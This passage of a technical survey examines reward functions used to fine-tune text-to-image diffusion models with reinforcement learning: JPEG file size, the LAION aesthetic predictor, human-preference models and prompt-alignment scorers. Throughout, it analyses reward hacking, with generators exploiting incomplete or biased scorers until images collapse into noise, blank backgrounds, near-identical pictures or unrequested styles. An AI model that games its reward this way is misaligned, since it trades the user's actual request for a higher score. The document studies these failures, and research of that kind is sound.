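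The loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The standard doesn't prescribe a table, but an annex in the ISO/IEC (1993) edition gives two examples based on measurements of what people can see. The first row of the luminance table, which *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* reprints, is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, ordered from coarse patterns to fine ones. A coefficient of 25 becomes 2 in the second position but 0 in the last, so the image keeps faint shading but loses equally faint stripes.

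Entropy coding then writes the whole numbers as bits, using shorter codes for more common values. For the DC coefficient, the encoder stores only the difference from the previous block's. It lists the AC coefficients in a zigzag order from coarse to fine, so zeros tend to fall at the end of the list, where a single end-of-block code replaces them.

In a flat block where every pixel has a brightness of 150 on a scale from 0 to 255, the encoder subtracts 128 from each pixel, which leaves 22. The DC coefficient is eight times that, 176, and dividing by 16 gives 11. All 63 AC coefficients are zero. If the previous block was equally bright, the DC difference is also zero, which has the shortest code in the ISO/IEC example table, at two bits. The end-of-block code adds four bits, so the encoder stores all 64 pixels in six bits.

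Now suppose each pixel is randomly black or white with equal probability. After the subtraction, every pixel is about 127.5 from zero. The transform preserves the sum of the squares, and for random noise that sum is spread evenly across the coefficients on average, so their typical size is also about 127.5. A coefficient becomes zero only if it is smaller than half its divisor, and the largest divisor in the luminance table is 121. On average, about 52 of the 63 AC coefficients remain nonzero. Each needs at least three bits, two for the shortest available code and one for the value, so the block takes at least 156 bits, 26 times as many as the flat block.

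A 512 by 512 pixel image has 4,096 luminance blocks. They would take about 3 kB if all were flat and equally bright, and at least 80 kB if all were noisy. The actual sizes depend on the encoder's quality setting, which scales the divisors. A higher setting widens the gap because rounding removes less of the noise, while a flat block still takes six bits.

These sums are enough to predict what each reward favours. Rewarding small files favours blocks that resemble their neighbours and contain little fine detail, which means plain backgrounds, soft outlines and smooth surfaces. Rewarding large files favours strong fine detail in every block. Sharp edges increase file size because each one takes many wave patterns to build, but noise across the whole picture increases it more.

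### What training produced

When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, the model removed the backgrounds from its images and smoothed the animals. When they rewarded large files, it sharpened edges and added high-frequency noise. With further training, the noise increased until no recognisable content remained.

The published example of total collapse comes from the large-file task, but Black and colleagues report that in all their tasks the model eventually destroyed any meaningful content. In the small-file task, the likely end point is a canvas of a single colour, because such an image compresses to a very small file. The paper includes example pictures but no ratings of how recognisable the animals were at each stage, so it is unclear how much the model could reduce file size before people began to have trouble naming the animal.

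Clark and colleagues took up the same task with DRaFT, using their differentiable stand-in for file size. If $c$ stands for compression by a fixed factor of four and $d$ for decompression, the reward is

$$r(x_0)=-\|x_0-d(c(x_0))\|^2,$$

which is highest when the picture comes back unchanged. This isn't the same as a small file. Suppose the divisor is 61. A coefficient of 122 becomes 2 and comes back as exactly 122, so there is no error, although the encoder has to spend several bits on it. A coefficient of 30 becomes 0, which costs almost nothing to store but leaves an error of 30. The reward in DRaFT favours the first coefficient, and a reward for small files favours the second.

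The results looked similar. The model trained for compressibility produced simple subjects with little fine detail on backgrounds of uniform colour. Reversing the sign of the reward filled both subject and background with fine detail. When Clark and colleagues pushed the reversed reward too far, the pictures developed strong textures and lost meaning, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms.

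The two experiments used different algorithms and reward formulas, so the blank backgrounds and the noise are unlikely to be specific to DDPO or to counting bytes. But both started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they don't show how quickly a newer generator would deteriorate.

### An exact score with an incomplete objective

By the end of the large-file run, the pictures were useless, but the score was still exact. A JPEG encoder has no training examples, and it measures the size of a noisy picture as correctly as that of a photograph. Scoring errors that grow as a model's pictures become less like the scorer's training examples therefore cannot explain the failure.

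The failure comes from what the reward leaves out. The prompt $c$ doesn't affect its value:

$$r(x_0,c)=\pm\,\mathrm{size}(x_0).$$

The file-size reward does not depend on the prompt. A grey square earns the same reward for "a walrus" as for "a zebra", and the picture with the smallest file is the same for all 398 prompts. Nor does the reward depend on whether the picture shows an animal, or anything else. JPEG's quantisation tables take some account of human vision, but only of which lost details people would notice, not of whether people could tell what the picture shows.

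The animals stayed recognisable for a while because training began with a model that could already draw them, and each update changed it only slightly. Clearing the background saves many bytes and leaves the animal in place. But the reward does not measure whether an animal is present, and once the background is empty, most of the remaining bytes are in the animal. An attractive picture of a smooth bird on a plain background is therefore an intermediate stage of training, and nothing in the reward alone prevents the bird from being simplified further.

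A developer who uses a file-size reward has to add a safeguard, such as a second reward for matching the prompt, a penalty for moving away from the base model, or early stopping.

Because file size is measured exactly, these runs are a limited guide to learned scorers. An aesthetic predictor leaves out some of what matters in a picture and also makes scoring errors, and we can't use the file-size runs to estimate how much damage each would do. The runs do show that an omission can ruin the pictures even when there are no scoring errors.

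### Whether noise is the correct answer

One could fairly object that nothing went wrong. The model was rewarded for large files, and it learned to produce them. On this view, noise is the correct answer to the stated task, and a model that stopped at generating furry animals with sharp whiskers would have solved it less well.

*Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) still uses both JPEG tasks to test a training method, because file size is a reward without a gradient. If the aim is only to test whether an algorithm can raise such a reward, a bigger file is a success whatever the picture looks like.

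Most people who work with the file-size reward seem to want more than small files. *CoDe* (2025) steers an existing model towards small files without changing its weights. At intervals during denoising, it generates several continuations of the unfinished picture and keeps the most promising one. A method that makes this choice at every step could reach a higher reward, but its pictures strayed much further from those of the base model. Before over-optimisation set in, CoDe obtained almost the same reward with less than half the KL divergence. Its pictures also matched the prompt better. The paper counts both results in CoDe's favour, which makes sense only if small files are not the sole aim.

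File size can also be a real requirement. *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a single model to accept a requested file size along with the prompt. It divided sizes into four bands, with boundaries at 60, 85 and 110 kB, and the model produced varied pictures in the requested bands. Pictures of 5 kB and 55 kB both fall in the lowest band, so a model that has reached that band gains little by removing more of the picture.

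Black and colleagues describe overoptimisation as reaching a high reward "in a non-useful way", which implies that the images should have some use beyond their file size. They also took the images for their main results from checkpoints before visible deterioration. If file size had been the whole aim, they wouldn't have needed a diffusion model, because a few lines of code can make a small file by filling a canvas with one colour, or a large one by filling it with random pixels.

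As with the turtles, what counts as "exploitation" depends on the target. If the target is file size alone, it is the same as the proxy reward, so exploitation is impossible by definition. If people must also be able to recognise the animal, removing the background is progress, and exploitation begins when shrinking the file further makes the animal harder to recognise. If the target is natural-looking photographs, exploitation begins earlier, when the backgrounds go blank. The pictures and the reward curve are the same in each case, and the curve can keep rising smoothly after the pictures stop being useful.

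## Rewards for aesthetic quality and human preference

File size is easy to measure, but attractiveness has no formula, so developers train a scorer on human judgements. An aesthetic predictor is trained on ratings of single images and takes only the image as input. A preference model is trained on people's choices between two images generated for the same prompt, and usually takes the prompt as input too.

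### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION, a non-profit organisation, collected billions of captioned images from the web and wanted to pick out the attractive ones. Its team trained small models to predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

Black and colleagues put the training set at 176,000 ratings, but this counts only ratings of AI-generated pictures that users had requested from early image models. LAION also included 15,000 rated logos and about 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com.

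The predictor works on an image's CLIP embedding. Black and colleagues call it a linear model, while Clark and colleagues call it a feedforward neural network. A published version of the code, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, explains the difference. It stacks five linear layers, but the nonlinear functions that would normally separate them are switched off, and a chain of linear layers computes nothing more than one linear layer can. The score is therefore

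$$s(x)=b+w\cdot e(x)=b+\|w\|\cos\theta,$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding, scaled to length one, $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers from training, and $\theta$ is the angle between $e(x)$ and $w$. Schuhmann reports that some nonlinear networks predicted the ratings slightly better. The team chose the linear model anyway because, in its own subjective view, that model's top-ranked web images looked best.

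Stable Diffusion's developers trained version 1 on the 600 million images that this predictor had scored 5 or higher. Black and colleagues later used the same predictor as a reward, applying its standard to the model a second time.

### Why one style can win for every prompt

As with file size, the prompt does not appear in the formula. Images score highest when their embeddings point along $w$, which is the same direction for every prompt.

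In practice the subject still affects the score, but training removes most of that effect because DDPO subtracts the mean reward for each prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that photographs of wolves score 5.6 and paintings of wolves 6.4, while photographs of toasters score 4.8 and paintings of toasters 5.6. If half the samples for each prompt are paintings, every photograph ends up at $-0.4$ and every painting at $+0.4$. The updates then favour paintings for both prompts, and would do so even if the second prompt were "a photo of a toaster".

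This argument assumes that turning a photograph into a painting moves the embedding in roughly the same direction for every subject. That is only approximately true, but a search by Clark and colleagues supports it. They kept the image model fixed and searched for the prompt wording with the highest aesthetic score. The best wording described a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of each animal in cinematic, golden-hour light. This single template raised the score across the animals without any reinforcement learning, so the tendency towards painting comes at least partly from the scorer.

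The scorer favours some kinds of art over others. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on about 81,000 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Cityscapes had a median score of 5.97 and portraits 5.90, against 5.36 for illustrations and 4.94 for abstract paintings. Picasso's median was 5.51, and that of Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, was 7.09. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the training data are mostly artwork, but the audit by Taylor and colleagues suggests that high scores go more narrowly to polished, realistic pictures, including many photographs.

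### Training on the aesthetic score

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal such as a cat, a llama or a bee. The base model produced naturalistic pictures of these animals, but after training it produced drawings and paintings.

Universal guidance is an alternative to DDPO that leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished picture, scores it, and uses the scorer's gradient to adjust the step. Over 50 samples for the prompt "wolf", the average score was 5.95 for the base model, 6.14 for universal guidance, and 6.63 for DDPO after 20,000 reward queries. The standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the DDPO-trained model.

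The higher scores carried over to new prompts. Black and colleagues tracked the reward on 38 animals left out of training and on 50 everyday objects, such as a chair and a coffee cup. It rose almost as much for the unseen animals as for the training animals, and less for the objects. They fairly describe this as generalisation, but a flaw in the reward can generalise too. A model that has learned to render every animal as a painting can do the same to a coffee cup, whether or not the user wants a painting.

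Clark and colleagues report a bug in the original aesthetic reward code, which makes the exact numbers uncertain. It is unclear whether the bug also affected the wolf comparison. If all three averages contain the same error, their order would probably not change, but I would not rely much on the absolute values.

The corrected rerun reached an average of 7.4, which is extremely high for this predictor. By Schuhmann's counts, only 625,000 of LAION's 2.37 billion images with English captions, about one in 3,800, score 6.5 or more. Web images that score as high as the rerun's average are therefore very rare, and there is less reason to trust the predictor at that level.

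Clark and colleagues used the same 45 prompts for DRaFT, which passes the scorer's gradient back into the generator. Their smaller runs used 2,000 updates with four images each and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips. DRaFT did worse on the aesthetic reward when they passed the gradient through more than the last ten denoising steps. Every method they compared eventually collapsed into producing near-identical images.

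The linear formula makes this loss of variety less surprising. Every picture scores higher when its embedding moves in the same direction, and no term in the reward favours pictures that differ from one another. The formula's linearity may also explain why dropout in the scorer failed to help. Randomly switching off units in a purely linear network makes each score noisier, but on average the score still rises in the same direction, so over many updates the generator moves the same way.

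Clark and colleagues then added a reward for variety. They paired the pictures in each batch and rewarded differences within each pair, measured either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. Neither worked satisfactorily. A large weight on LPIPS made the pictures differ, but it lowered their aesthetic scores and left them overly stylised. The usual alternative is a KL penalty.

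### Models trained on choices between images

People may find it easier to choose between two pictures than to rate one from 1 to 10, and they can also take the prompt into account when choosing. Three widely used preference models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, date from 2023. ImageReward builds on BLIP, an image-and-text network related to CLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of a large CLIP model. PickScore's data came from a web application where users wrote prompts, generated pairs of pictures and chose between them. For HPSv2, researchers took prompts from existing collections, generated pictures with many models, and told annotators to consider how well the pictures matched the prompt. The newer HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained on more than a million pairs.

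The standard way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set out for images. If people chose image $x_w$ over image $x_l$ for the prompt $c$, the model gives that choice the probability

$$P(x_w\succ x_l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

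and training minimises $-\log P$ over all the recorded choices.

For example, suppose the prompt is "a green rabbit", picture A is a beautiful brown rabbit with a score of 1.1, and picture B is a plain green one with a score of 0.8. The difference is 0.3, so the model gives A a 57% chance of being preferred. If the annotator chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.43\approx0.85$, and the update raises B's score relative to A's. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.55, and the update increases the difference between the scores.

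The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither, so a score of 1.1 is meaningful only relative to the score of another picture for the same prompt. The loss also sets no level at which a picture is attractive enough, so a reinforcement learning run can keep gaining reward from small increases in whatever distinguished the chosen pictures from the rejected ones.

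A choice records which picture the annotator preferred but not the reason. Su and colleagues separate the score into two parts,

$$r(x,c)=a(x)+m(x,c),$$

where $a(x)$ is the picture's average score over all prompts and $m(x,c)$ is what remains for this particular prompt. The first part mostly reflects general appeal, and the second reflects how well the picture matches the prompt. In the example, A might have an appeal of 1.5 and a match of $-0.4$, and B an appeal of 0.3 and a match of 0.5. The brown rabbit then wins although the prompt asked for green. Reinforcement learning receives only the total, so a gain in appeal can pay for a loss in accuracy.

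Su and colleagues tested how well these scorers interpret pictures by pairing the same picture with a correct caption and an incorrect one. A scorer passed if it scored the correct caption higher, so guessing would give 50%. Winoground uses captions that arrange the same things differently, WhatsUp tests positions, and the counting questions come from CVBench. The first column below shows how accurately each scorer predicted human choices on ImageReward's test set.

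| Scorer | Human choices | Winoground | WhatsUp | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The three older preference models score close to chance on all three reading tests. HPSv3 scores higher than they do, but lower than the Qwen model it was trained from. Preference training made it about 10 percentage points better at predicting human choices and about 17 points worse on Winoground.

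Su and colleagues blame the data, because the chosen picture often both looks better and matches the prompt better, so a scorer can do well by learning only which picture looks better. Their results with added caption data support this explanation. They trained a smaller vision-language model on about 120,000 ordinary pairs plus 37,000 in which the same picture came with a correct and an incorrect caption. It predicted human choices with 66.3% accuracy, about as well as HPSv3, and was much better than existing preference models at recognizing what pictures show.

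Training a generator on preference models has improved how well its images match the prompt. Clark and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The base model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, while the trained model almost always did. But the trained model also produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on HPSv2 alone tended to make pictures more colourful and less photographic. These failures are consistent with a score that gives general appeal more weight than some of the user's requests.

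### Richer pictures with lower scores

A preference model can also make the opposite mistake and give an attractive picture a lower score because it contains things the prompt didn't mention. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite short prompts with more detail. They generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and compared the average scores.

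| Scorer | Short prompt | Richer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The four scorers that take the text into account gave the richer pictures lower scores, and the LAION predictor, which doesn't, gave them higher ones. Ba and colleagues explain the drop with information theory. They divide the information in a picture $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and the extra part, $I(v|t)$, and suggest that CLIP's similarity behaves roughly like

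$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}.$$

If the text contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them plus 5 more, the score is $4/\sqrt{4\times9}\approx0.67$. With 12 extra units instead of 5, the score falls to 0.5, although the picture still shows everything in the prompt. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP doesn't compute these quantities, but it predicts the right direction.

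The drops vary a lot in size. Each can be compared with the gain Ba and colleagues obtained by training the same generator on that scorer. ImageReward's drop of 0.041 is about 40% of the gain from training on ImageReward. PickScore's drop of 0.022 is only about 3% of the corresponding gain, and HPSv2's is a single unit in the last reported digit. The finding is therefore fairly strong for ImageReward and weak for the other two preference models.

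Another test by Ba and colleagues suggests the opposite. They paired pictures that people had preferred in PickScore's dataset with new pictures they made from richer prompts using state-of-the-art generators. PickScore scored the richer picture higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72% and ImageReward in 58%. However, the richer pictures also came from better generators, an advantage that could easily outweigh a small penalty for extra detail.

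Both tests rely on the assumption that the richer picture is better. That is probably often true, but someone who asks for a simple drawing of a cat may not want a furnished living room behind it, and for that user it would be correct to give the richer picture a lower score.

Ba and colleagues built a scorer that takes only the picture as input, and trained it to rank richer pictures highest. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained on this scorer to the base model in 71% of comparisons, and to a generator trained on PickScore in 62%. Training on PickScore also reduced the generator's accuracy on colours from 80% to 74%, as measured by an object-detection test. The PickScore generator still had the highest LAION aesthetic score of all the trained generators, 6.92, so the LAION score did not reveal the problem with colour.

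### Taste or exploitation

When a model trained on the aesthetic score starts producing paintings of wolves instead of photographs, it may be producing what people prefer. LAION's raters scored pictures by how much they liked them, and they liked artwork. The prompt "wolf" doesn't specify a photograph. On this view, the base model produced photographs only because its training set contained many of them, and reinforcement learning moved its output closer to people's taste.

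The ratings don't quite establish this, because the raters judged pictures of many subjects, made in many ways, and nobody showed them the same subject as both a photograph and a painting. The art-like pictures in the dataset may also have had better composition or fewer visible errors, particularly since many came from early AI generators. A linear model could then give higher scores to an artistic style because of qualities that merely accompanied it.

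The scores also reflect the taste of the people who rated the images. Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's history through public records and found that its ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When they used the predictor to score works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, none from the African, Egyptian or Islamic collections reached 6.5. Other users may have no reason to want the style these raters prefer.

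Even perfectly accurate aesthetic ratings would not measure whether an image has the style its prompt names. A user who types "a photo of a wolf" and gets a beautiful painting has still received the wrong thing. The ratings also don't measure variety, because nobody rated sets of pictures for it. A person who gives one golden-lit oil painting a 9 may not want a hundred nearly identical ones.

I think the change of style is legitimate when the prompt leaves the style open and people prefer the new pictures in a direct comparison. It becomes exploitation when the model overrides a requested style, or when further training raises the score without making people like the pictures more. Neither Black and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues asked people to compare pictures from successive stages of their aesthetic runs, so we don't know when that point came. The final collapse into near-identical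 images is much more clearly exploitation, since hardly anyone using an image generator wants the same picture every time.

### Biases found by 2026

Newer preference models still pull generators towards a single style, though the style can change. Su and colleagues trained generators on HPSv3 and found a tendency towards photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces, whatever the prompt. When one prompt asked for a two-dimensional vector logo on a white background, the trained generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. The LAION predictor, by contrast, turned photographs into paintings. The evidence for HPSv3 is a set of example pictures, which doesn't show how often this happens. Ban and colleagues found that picture quality declined when they trained on a preference model alone, which suggests that recent, larger generators remain vulnerable too.

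Much of the evidence on social biases concerns the older scorers. Taylor and colleagues found that images were more likely than chance to pass the LAION predictor's 6.5 threshold if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. This doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows and the women may have appeared in different kinds of photographs.

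Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tried to isolate the effect of skin tone by lightening or darkening the skin in 210 photographs of real faces and leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. On average, both edits lowered the scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore. Changing the lightness of the area outside the skin had a similar effect, so these scorers appear to penalise the editing more than a particular skin tone.

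When Xu used the LAION predictor to pick the best of four versions of a generated face, its choices shifted towards darker skin by 26 degrees on a standard scale of skin lightness. On real photographs the shift was close to zero, so an audit that used only generated faces would have greatly overstated the bias on real ones. For HPSv2, the shift changed direction between generated and real faces.

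A scorer with little bias on edited photographs could still change who appears in a generator's pictures, because race involves much more than skin lightness and training amplifies small, consistent differences. Xu describes an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues (CVPR 2026) of pictures generated after optimisation. When a generator was optimised for ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black subjects as White. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexual content by 19% for women and 7% for men. Xu notes that these results don't conflict with Xu's own experiment, which measured how the scorers respond to one small edit, not what a generator produces after many updates.

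## Prompt-image alignment scored by vision-language models

A prompt-alignment reward measures how well an image matches its prompt. If the prompt asks for a green rabbit, a beautiful brown one should score lower than a green one. No formula can measure this match directly from pixels and text, so a trained network has to interpret the image first, and its errors become part of the reward. Researchers have tried four main designs.

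### Comparing embeddings

CLIPScore is the simplest. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for grading captions, so in their tests the picture stayed fixed and the text varied. The program takes a picture and a text, turns each into a CLIP embedding, and returns

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c)=2.5\,\max\big(\cos(e_x,e_c),\,0\big),$$

where $e_x$ is the picture's embedding and $e_c$ the text's. The cosines they observed were never negative and rarely exceeded 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. In reinforcement learning the factor has no effect once the program divides by the group's standard deviation, and some researchers simply use the cosine.

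CLIPScore usually gives a lower score to a caption that names the wrong object. Hessel and colleagues paired 32,000 photographs with a correct caption and one containing a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and the correct caption scored higher in 87% of cases. The metric is less reliable when a caption assigns properties to the wrong objects. In caption tests by Su and colleagues, CLIP scored the correct caption higher 90% of the time when the wrong one added something to the scene, but only 72% when the wrong one swapped the attributes of two objects.

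Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, attribute this to CLIP's well-documented tendency to treat a text much like a bag of words, registering which words occur but largely losing how they relate. "A red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" therefore have similar embeddings, and any picture gets nearly the same score for both. Training on such a reward does little to discourage a generator from mixing up the colours.

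The score also depends on style. According to *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. A generator can therefore gain or lose reward by changing the style of a picture that already shows everything in the prompt.

### Describing the picture

The reward that Black and colleagues used replaces the comparison of a picture with a text by a comparison of two texts. LLaVA receives the generated picture with the question "what is happening in this image?" and returns a short description. A language network then turns each word of the prompt and of the description into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore recall looks up the closest match in the description $d$ for each word of the prompt $c$, and averages the similarities:

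$$R(c,d)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i\in c}\max_{j\in d}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA's description is "a dolphin on a beach next to a bicycle", "dolphin" and "bike" have close matches in the description but "riding" doesn't, which lowers the score. Mentioning the beach doesn't lower it, because recall measures only how well the description covers the prompt.

This reward does not reflect anything that LLaVA leaves out of its description. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *TIFA* that captioning models may skip a picture's most important content, citing a caption that mentions only a field of grass with trees in the background. A generator that had drawn the requested animal in that field would get no credit for it.

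The descriptions also make the reward noisy. In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 768 pairs of pictures that shared the first 19 of their 20 denoising steps. The two pictures in a pair looked the same to the researchers, although their JPEG file sizes differed. Yet in many pairs the BERTScores differed by more than 0.01, while a training run raised the average by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers recommend CLIPScore instead because it differed by less than 0.01 in almost every pair, but gains in CLIPScore are small too, which weakens the case for it. In their DDPO runs, the average CLIPScore on new prompts rose by 0.018 for one type of prompt and by less than 0.001 for another.

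### Asking a list of questions

TIFA breaks the prompt into parts and checks each one. For "a photo of three dogs", a language model (GPT-3 in the original version) first extracts the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs", then writes two questions about each. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?", with the expected answer "yes", and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops those on which the two models disagree. Finally, a visual question-answering model receives the picture and answers the remaining questions. The score is the share it gets right:

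$$\text{TIFA}(x,c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}_i(x)=\text{expected}_i(c)\big].$$

Unlike a single similarity score, the questions show a developer which parts of the prompt the image failed to match. Hu, Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the filtered questions by hand and found only seven unreasonable ones. However, the list can still give some parts of a prompt too much weight. For example, a picture with two dogs fails both questions about the number, so it loses two points for one mistake.

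Cho and colleagues also found that a question-answering model could contradict itself about a picture without a motorcycle, answering first that there was no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. Their Davidsonian Scene Graph limits each question to one fact and records which questions depend on others, so the program skips the colour question if the model finds no motorcycle.

Skipping questions that depend on a failed one can change the score a lot. For the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors", five questions cover the motorcycle, its colour, the doors, their chipped paint and the motorcycle's position. A picture that shows only the doors scores 3 out of 5 if the model answers that there is no motorcycle but then wrongly answers that the motorcycle is blue. If the program skips the colour question and counts it as failed, the score is 2 out of 5. Without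 this rule, a generator could earn credit for the colour of an object it hadn't drawn.

Neither list covers anything the prompt doesn't mention, such as deformed limbs, and some facts in a prompt can't be verified from the image. For a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure", the Davidsonian method produced a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

Question lists also give a coarse reward. TIFA's benchmark averages 6.3 questions per prompt, and six questions allow only seven different scores. If every picture in a group passes the same number of questions, the generator learns nothing from that group, even if some pictures are clearly better than others. Developers have since extended the idea to rubrics, which are longer checklists that can cover more than the prompt's content.

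### The probability of "yes"

VQAScore, which *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced, asks one question about the whole prompt: "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The program doesn't wait for the model to write an answer. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c)=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid x,\ \text{question about }c).$$

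Two images that would both get the answer "yes" can thus get different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.91. This avoids most ties, but group normalisation can magnify tiny differences in the model's confidence.

The single question also handles "yes-bias", the answering model's tendency to answer yes too readily, better than a list does. Chen and colleagues note that question lists tend to suffer from this bias. In a list, it turns failures into passes and erases differences between pictures. In VQAScore, subtracting the group mean removes a bias that raises the probability by the same amount for every picture, but not one that varies with the picture.

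The scorer returns no explanation, so a developer can't tell whether the colour, the number or the position lowered a score to 0.8. With a long prompt, the model may also give a high score when one detail is missing. But Chen and colleagues found that, for four of the five open models they tested, the single question agreed with people's ratings more closely than a question list did. The single question also takes less compute.

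The results depend heavily on which model answers the question. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B a similar question ("Is this a good image of…?") and used its probability of "Yes" as the score. It picked the correct caption in 96% of the cases with exchanged attributes, compared with 72% for CLIP. It did less well at counting. Its result on CVBench was modest, and on CountBench, whose pictures contain up to ten objects, it scored 86%, compared with 83% for CLIP. A generator trained on this score would therefore receive many wrong signals about the number of objects.

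A newer scorer, *DEPICT* (2026), combines VQAScore with a list of questions. A vision-language model answers each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt, and the scorer compares the answers. To answer from the prompt, the model has to infer what a correct picture should show, including things the prompt only implies. The same model also produces the VQAScore part, so misinterpreting a word could affect both answers and the VQAScore.

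### Dolphins on bicycles

Black and colleagues tested the LLaVA reward on 135 prompts, such as "a llama playing chess", that combined each of the 45 animals from their aesthetic runs with each of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. They used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on all the prompts together.

The published samples match their prompts much better as training goes on. The reward also rises, but the improvement looks smaller on the reward curves than in the images. Black and colleagues explain that a small change in BERTScore can reflect a large difference in relevance. They report no human ratings of how well the images match their prompts, so the only evidence of improvement is the reward and the sample images.

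During training, the model began to draw some prompts that the base model never drew correctly, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A reinforcement learning update can only favour pictures that the model has already produced, so at first no update could reinforce a correct dolphin picture. But all the prompts share the same network, and the base model could already draw some other animals on bikes. Updates that made those pictures more common also changed how the network drew "riding a bike" in general, until some samples for the dolphin prompt succeeded and earned rewards.

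Black and colleagues conclude that the dolphin prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone, because there would have been "no reward signal". This is plausible but a little too strong, because BERTScore gives partial credit. A dolphin beside a bike should score higher than a dolphin without one, and the per-prompt normalisation would enlarge that difference. A run on the dolphin prompt alone would test their conclusion.

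The effect extended beyond the training prompts. The samples include a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam, an activity that was not in the training set. Black and colleagues show this with sample images but report no scores for it.

### The drift to cartoons

Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons or other artwork, although neither the prompts nor the reward specified a style. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that animals doing human activities appear more often in illustrations than in photographs, so the base model may have learned to associate a bear washing dishes with a cartoon. Training the model to produce the requested scene more often would then make the cartoon style more common too. The second is that LLaVA may recognise simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily, so a cartoon would earn a higher reward than an equally accurate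 photograph.

If the first explanation is right, the scorer may be entirely unbiased, and the problem comes from what the generator learned earlier. If the second is right, the scorer rewards pictures for being easy to interpret. Comparing LLaVA's scores for photographs and cartoons of the same scenes could distinguish the two explanations, but Black and colleagues did not do this.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues later trained the same base model with DDPO on the same animal prompts, but used CLIPScore as the reward. Most of the pictures again became cartoons, so the drift doesn't require LLaVA. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because LLaVA's image encoder is itself a CLIP network and the two rewards may share a bias toward simple pictures.

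The scorer is a more likely cause of what happened with their other prompts. When they trained on prompts such as a fruit in a given colour, or one object to the left of another, the backgrounds tended to become a single colour. The popularity of animal cartoons can't explain that. But a plain background removes content that the prompt didn't mention, and Ba and colleagues' analysis of CLIP suggests that such content lowers the score. The small-file reward produced similar blank backgrounds, but here the reward was for matching the prompt.

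Like the paintings of wolves, a cartoon can satisfy a prompt that doesn't specify a style, but it doesn't serve anyone who wanted a photograph or a choice of styles.

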